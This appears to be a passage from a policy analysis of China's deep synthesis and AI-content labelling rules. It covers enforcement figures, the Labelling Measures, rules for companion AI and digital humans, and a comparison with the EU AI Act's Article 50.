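| April to June 2025, first phase of campaign | AI misuse, including face and voice cloning | over 960,000 | nearly 3,700 |
| Announced 14 November 2025 | Impersonation of public figures in marketing | over 8,700 | over 11,000 |
| Announced February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| 2026 campaign, up to 2 September | AI misuse, including false, violent and vulgar content | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 |
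| Announced 6 November 2026 | Impersonation of public figures | over 47,000 | 3,961 |

The 2026 campaign removed almost six times as much content as the first phase of the 2025 campaign, but it lasted longer and covered more kinds of content. Both totals include violations of rules other than the Provisions. A fake celebrity advert may break rules on advertising, fraud, likeness and labelling at once, and a violent cartoon may break content rules even if it is correctly labelled.

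The two actions on impersonation are easier to compare. Between 2025 and 2026 the number of items rose more than fivefold, while the number of accounts fell by almost two-thirds. Impersonators may have become fewer but busier, or platforms may have searched more thoroughly for copies of the same clip. The 2026 action was also somewhat wider, covering accounts that used famous faces to attract followers or spread rumours. The CAC's examples range from cloned voices selling goods to invented reports that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. All of them concern people who posted such material, not the makers of the tools, and the notice does not name any rule that they broke.

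The Shanghai figures from 2025 are also hard to interpret. If the city and the national regulator counted in the same way, Shanghai accounted for roughly 85% of the items removed across China in the first phase. Several large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, have their headquarters there, so the local office can report removals of posts by people all over the country. The total may depend heavily on what a few companies choose to count.

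The figures also leave out the total amount of unlabelled content. A platform that removes 100,000 unlabelled clips may have caught nearly all of them or a tiny fraction, and a rise from one year to the next may reflect better enforcement or just more AI-generated content. Some removals may also be wrong. In one of its eight cases, the Beijing Internet Court held a platform liable for breach of contract after it used an algorithm to detect AI-generated content without giving the user an adequate explanation.

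The CAC has shown that it can get large companies to act. According to Xinhua, Douyin, Weibo, Tencent and other platforms expanded their databases for recognising manipulated faces and cloned voices during the 2026 campaign, and the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo rechecked apps they had already listed. These steps are close to the duties in Articles 10 and 13 of the Provisions, although the Xinhua report mentions only the later rules on generative AI and labelling. But this account comes from the regulator that demanded the improvements, and it does not include error rates.

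### Measuring how often labels appear

An independent test could measure how accurately platforms and tools label clips, which the campaign figures don't show. A tester would make clips with a range of Chinese tools, check each file for a visible label and an embedded mark, post the clips on the main platforms and record how many still showed a label to other users. The sample would also need genuine clips, because a platform could get a perfect score on synthetic ones by labelling everything.

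Chinese authorities already publish tests of this kind on other problems. In September 2025 the national internet emergency centre released the results of an exercise in which 559 security researchers examined 15 AI products from ten companies. They found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large AI models, according to Merits & Tree. The number of products and the search method were known, so another team could repeat the exercise and compare results. The campaign notices on AI content contain no comparable information about labels.

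The closest official figure comes from a different labelling drive, which began in May 2026 and covered short videos of invented or staged events, such as a fake delivery rider collapsing at the roadside with a child. In nearly two months, platforms corrected or added labels more than 1.275 million times, according to Beijing News. They also removed about 241,000 videos. Missing and wrong labels were evidently very common on these platforms. However, the drive included staged scenes made with or without AI, and the regulator did not publish how many videos the platforms had checked.

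## Influence on later rules in China and abroad

The Provisions clearly shaped later Chinese rules on generative AI and labelling, but the case for influence abroad is much weaker. A later rule shows their influence if it cites them, copies their distinctive wording, or was drafted by people who say they drew on them. Timing alone doesn't show influence, because governments everywhere had to deal with the same face-swapping apps and chatbots, and a notice saying that AI made something is an obvious response. Shared wording isn't always proof either, because two rules can take the same phrase from a third.

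### The Generative AI Measures

The CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Generative AI Measures) in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. According to Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023), their labelling clause requires providers to tag generated images, videos and other content in accordance with the Provisions. Companies therefore had to consult Articles 16 and 17 of the Provisions to find out which content needed a label. Ten days after the measures took effect, the national committee for information security standards published practical guidelines for tagging content.

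The Generative AI Measures also require security assessments and filings from services with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization". This is weaker evidence of the Deep Synthesis Provisions' influence, since the phrase was already in the 2021 recommendation rules and its use in both later texts could have come from those rules.

The new measures go further on training data, which the Provisions mention only briefly. Providers must use lawful sources and respect intellectual property, and the law firm Han Kun says they should also keep a register of where their data came from. The measures are also clearer on two of the test cases for the definition of deep synthesis. They exempt a text generator that a firm builds only for its own staff, and they let the authorities act against services from abroad that break the rules. The measures do not change the wording of the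 Provisions, which still apply separately.

The filing system under these measures now also includes registration, a local procedure for products that call a model someone else has already filed. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November. September and October accounted for 133 of the filings and 224 of the registrations, so most of the newcomers were building on other companies' models. Such products must display the model's name and number, which lets users see whose technology they are using.

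### The Labelling Measures

The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labelling Measures) are even more closely linked to the Provisions. The three bodies that issued the Provisions issued the Labelling Measures with the broadcasting regulator on 7 March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. An English version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites the Provisions by article number. Services covered by the first paragraph of Article 17 of the Provisions must add visible labels, and providers must add embedded marks "in accordance with Article 16".

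The CAC, in its published answers on the Labelling Measures, calls them a normative document that details earlier rules. Such documents rank below departmental rules like the Provisions, so the basic duty to label still comes from the Provisions. The Labelling Measures specify how to carry it out for each medium.

| Medium | Where the visible label goes |
|---|---|
| Text | At the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between; or in the interface or around the text |
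| Audio | A spoken notice or rhythmic signal at the start, at the end or in between; or a notice in the interface |
| Images | At a suitable place on the image |
| Video | On the opening frame and around the player; optionally also in the middle or at the end |
| Virtual scenes | On the opening frame; optionally also while the scene continues |

If a provider offers a download, copy or export function, the resulting file must also contain the visible label. This helps keep the label on chatbot answers, but someone who selects a paragraph by hand and pastes it into an email can still omit it.

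The embedded mark goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive information at its head. It records that the content is synthetic, who provided the service and a number for the item. The measures only encourage digital watermarks, signals within the picture or sound itself. The CAC explains that watermarks in multimedia and hidden labels in text are still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. Metadata is cheap to add but easily lost, since anyone who records a video off the screen makes a new file without the original mark.

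The companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on the same day as the measures. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that China has both mandatory and recommended national standards; this one is mandatory. It fills in details that Article 16 of the Provisions had left open, setting out methods for adding text notices, corner marks, spoken notices and metadata, with examples in its annexes. The metadata format has reserved fields where companies can record whether a label is complete and still matches the content.

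The Labelling Measures also allow a provider to supply a clip without a visible label at the user's request. The user agreement must make the user responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep a log for at least six months. A film studio could get footage without a visible label to edit, but it would have to declare and label it before publishing.

The measures are clearer about removing labels than Article 18 of the Provisions, which does not mention intent. They forbid people to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. A website that accidentally destroys a label when it compresses a video does not break this ban, though Article 18 still applies. The measures also forbid harming others through improper labelling, which seems to cover someone who labels a genuine video as AI-made to discredit the person in it.

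But the measures do not specify when a service "might confuse or mislead the public". They repeat this test from Article 17 unchanged, so it is still unclear how strong a beauty filter must be before it needs a label.

### One unlabelled video on a platform

If someone crops the visible label out of a face-swap clip and posts the clip on a video site that has no AI tools of its own, the Provisions place hardly any duties on the site. Article 6 of the Labelling Measures, however, requires the site to check the clip.

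The site first checks the clip's metadata for a mark. If the mark clearly identifies the clip as synthetic, the site must display a prominent notice saying so. If there is no mark but Chen declares that the clip is AI-made, as the measures require of users, the notice must say that it may be synthetic. If there is no mark and Chen declares nothing, but the site detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice must say that the site suspects the clip is synthetic. In all three cases, the site must also add its own name or code and a content number to the metadata, which helps the next platform that receives the file.

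If Chen instead records the clip off the screen and says nothing, whether it gets labeled depends on the site's detector. The measures set no minimum accuracy, and the site must add the weakest notice only if it detects something. A site with a poor detector will therefore have fewer clips to label. A very sensitive detector would flag genuine videos, and the measures contain no appeal procedure for the people who posted them.

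### Companions, digital humans and cloned voices

China's Interim Measures for human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address users' emotional attachment to AI companions. A label does little for users who become attached despite knowing that their companion is a machine. The measures cover services for the public that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. Han Kun notes that they do not cover ordinary customer-service bots and work assistants.

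Providers of these services must remind users that they are talking to AI, and must not make emotional dependence an aim of the service. They must check users' ages and may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. If a user clearly talks of suicide or self-harm, the provider must offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The Provisions impose no such duties towards vulnerable users. Providers must also assess security at launch, and again on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The two sets of rules share security assessments and some other tools, but these are common in Chinese internet regulation, so the overlap is little evidence of where the drafters got them.

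Draft rules from April 2026 on digital humans, such as virtual presenters, would require a label reading "digital human" for as long as the character is on display. Providers would also have to delete a character based on a real person if that person withdrew consent. This deletion duty would be much stronger than the consent prompt in Article 14 of the Provisions.

China's Supreme People's Court strengthened the legal position of people like Wu in guidelines of 7 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), making or distributing a recognisable digital replica of someone without their consent infringes that person's rights. This covers cloned voices as well as faces, which avoids the doubt over whether Article 14 applies to newly generated speech. A provider can be liable if it learns that its system has produced infringing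 content and does not act in time, and users can be liable if they deliberately induce a system to produce it. Victims can ask for an injunction where delay could cause serious harm that is hard to repair, as with a fake sexual video.

The Provisions gave Wu a complaints channel but no right to compensation. The guidelines set out when courts should hold someone liable, but Wu still has to find out who made the clip and sue. Xinhua mentions the Labelling Measures as background but not the Provisions. The Civil Code's older articles on likeness and voice are a more likely source than the Provisions for this part of the guidelines.

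### The EU's rule on deepfakes

The best-known foreign counterpart to Article 17 is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. AI systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Amendments adopted in June granted that extension and also ban "nudifier" apps from December, as Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* explains.

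Under the EU's AI Act, a deepfake is an image, audio recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles "existing" people, things, places or events and that a person would wrongly take to be genuine. In the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, "existing" includes things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented flood could count. Whether something appears authentic depends partly on what its audience expects, so special effects in a feature film will usually fall outside the definition.

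This is close to Article 17's test of whether the public might be misled, but the EU gives the duty to different people. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires the provider of an AI tool to mark its output in a machine-readable form. The "deployer", an organisation or person who uses the tool professionally, must tell viewers about a deepfake.

| | China: the Provisions and the Labelling Measures | EU: Article 50 of the AI Act |
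|---|---|---|
| What needs a visible label | Output that might mislead the public, including text | Deepfakes, and some text on matters of public interest |
| Who must add it | Mainly the provider of the tool | The professional user |
| Private users | Must declare synthetic content they post | Exempt |
| Machine-readable mark | Required in metadata | Required, with no format set in the article |
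| Identity checks | Provider must verify users | None |
| Fines | None of their own | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

If Chen posts the face swap in the EU just for fun, the AI Act does not require Chen to label it. The app's provider must embed a mark that viewers may never see. If Chen regularly earns money from such clips, Chen becomes a deployer and must disclose that they are deepfakes.

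The EU rules also give more leeway to art and satire. The maker of a fake clip of a mayor announcing an umbrella tax would still have to disclose that it is fake, but if the clip is evidently satirical, the disclosure need not interfere with the humour. The Chinese rules require a prominent label on the opening frame and another around the player. The CAC's answers allow for separate rules on particular activities such as film-making, but the Labelling Measures contain no exception for satire.

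Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a label on AI-generated text only if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish a chatbot-drafted article without a label if a person has checked its substance, not just its spelling. Article 17 of China's Provisions has no such exemption.

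The EU's deepfake clause cannot have come from the Provisions, because it was proposed first. *European Commission: Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Ó Fathaigh, 2021) describes such a clause in the proposal of 21 April 2021, with a definition almost identical to the current one. China published its draft nine months later, in January 2022, according to DigiChina's translation. The 2021 proposal also had a broader exception for free expression and the arts. Fernandez, a researcher at the University of Luxembourg, criticised it for lacking an explicit sanction and a clear enforcer. The Commission now points to the fines in the table and to national market surveillance authorities.

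Chinese rules could still have influenced the EU Act in other ways. China's 2019 audiovisual rules, which already required labels, came before the EU proposal. European lawmakers also added the duty to include machine-readable marks after the 2021 proposal, so they could have known of Article 16 by then. They could equally have taken the idea from industry, which was developing watermarks and shared standards for recording where a file came from.

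The EU's Digital Services Act of October 2022 lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may use to reduce systemic risks, as Sekwenz (2026) explains in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*. The Labelling Measures go further by making specific checks compulsory, and not only for the largest platforms.

Platforms report labelling synthetic media far less often than removing it under the Digital Services Act. Sekwenz counted about 153 million reports between September 2023 and April 2026 on content classed as synthetic media. Platforms reported removing the content in about 130 million of these and labelling it in 1.4 million. They may have removed the content for reasons other than its being synthetic, and they may apply many labels without reporting them.

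### Did China set a model for other countries?

Sheehan calls China the first country to implement detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI, which makes it a plausible model for others. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) surveyed laws on online misinformation and related harms around the world. It classed about 4% of the binding laws, or roughly eleven, as requiring labels, watermarks or similar disclosures, or identity checks. This group includes the Provisions, the AI Act's transparency rules and a Taiwanese amendment on labelling advertisements. Almost all of it dates from after 2023, which is consistent with China having been a model.

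Abbas and colleagues sort laws by what they require and do not trace where legislators got their ideas. The timing of later laws abroad would look much the same if China had had no influence, because ChatGPT came out at almost the same time as the Provisions and gave legislators elsewhere their own reasons to act.

A better sign of borrowing would be a foreign law that copied the more unusual parts of the Chinese system, such as registering algorithms or making providers refute rumours. Article 50 contains neither. Other countries have also chosen different remedies. Singapore's 2024 election law bans online election advertising that contains realistic but false depictions of candidates, even if it is labelled. South Korea strengthened its criminal law on sexual deepfakes in the same year. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that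 South Korea also has a comprehensive AI statute, whereas China regulates AI through a series of separate rules. Denmark has proposed using copyright law to give people control over digital imitations of their appearance and voice.

A French bill of 2024 resembles the Chinese approach more closely because it combines mandatory labels for AI-generated images on social networks with detection duties for platforms. A Romanian bill also uses labels. These similarities are weak evidence that either country copied China, since any legislator who wants labels to stay on content shared on social media will soon consider giving platforms a role.

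Citations in drafting papers would be much better evidence of influence. Neither Article 50 nor the Commission's answers about it mention China, but texts of this kind rarely discuss foreign law, so the omission is weak evidence against Chinese influence. Any acknowledgement of that influence is more likely to appear in impact assessments, committee reports and accounts by the officials involved.

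China may also have borrowed ideas from abroad. The early Chinese debate drew on American research, and the CAC said it had studied regulation "at home and abroad" before publishing its draft, by which time the EU's proposal was public. This makes mutual borrowing plausible, but it does not show that the CAC took anything from the EU.

Some parts of the Chinese system would be hard to copy in countries where courts can strike down limits on speech. In 2024 the Bombay High Court invalidated Indian rules that let an official fact-checking unit identify false information about the government. In November 2025 Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down a criminal ban on false information. The Provisions' ban on fake news would probably face similar challenges in such countries, whereas a duty to label synthetic video does not require an official to decide whether the video's content is true.
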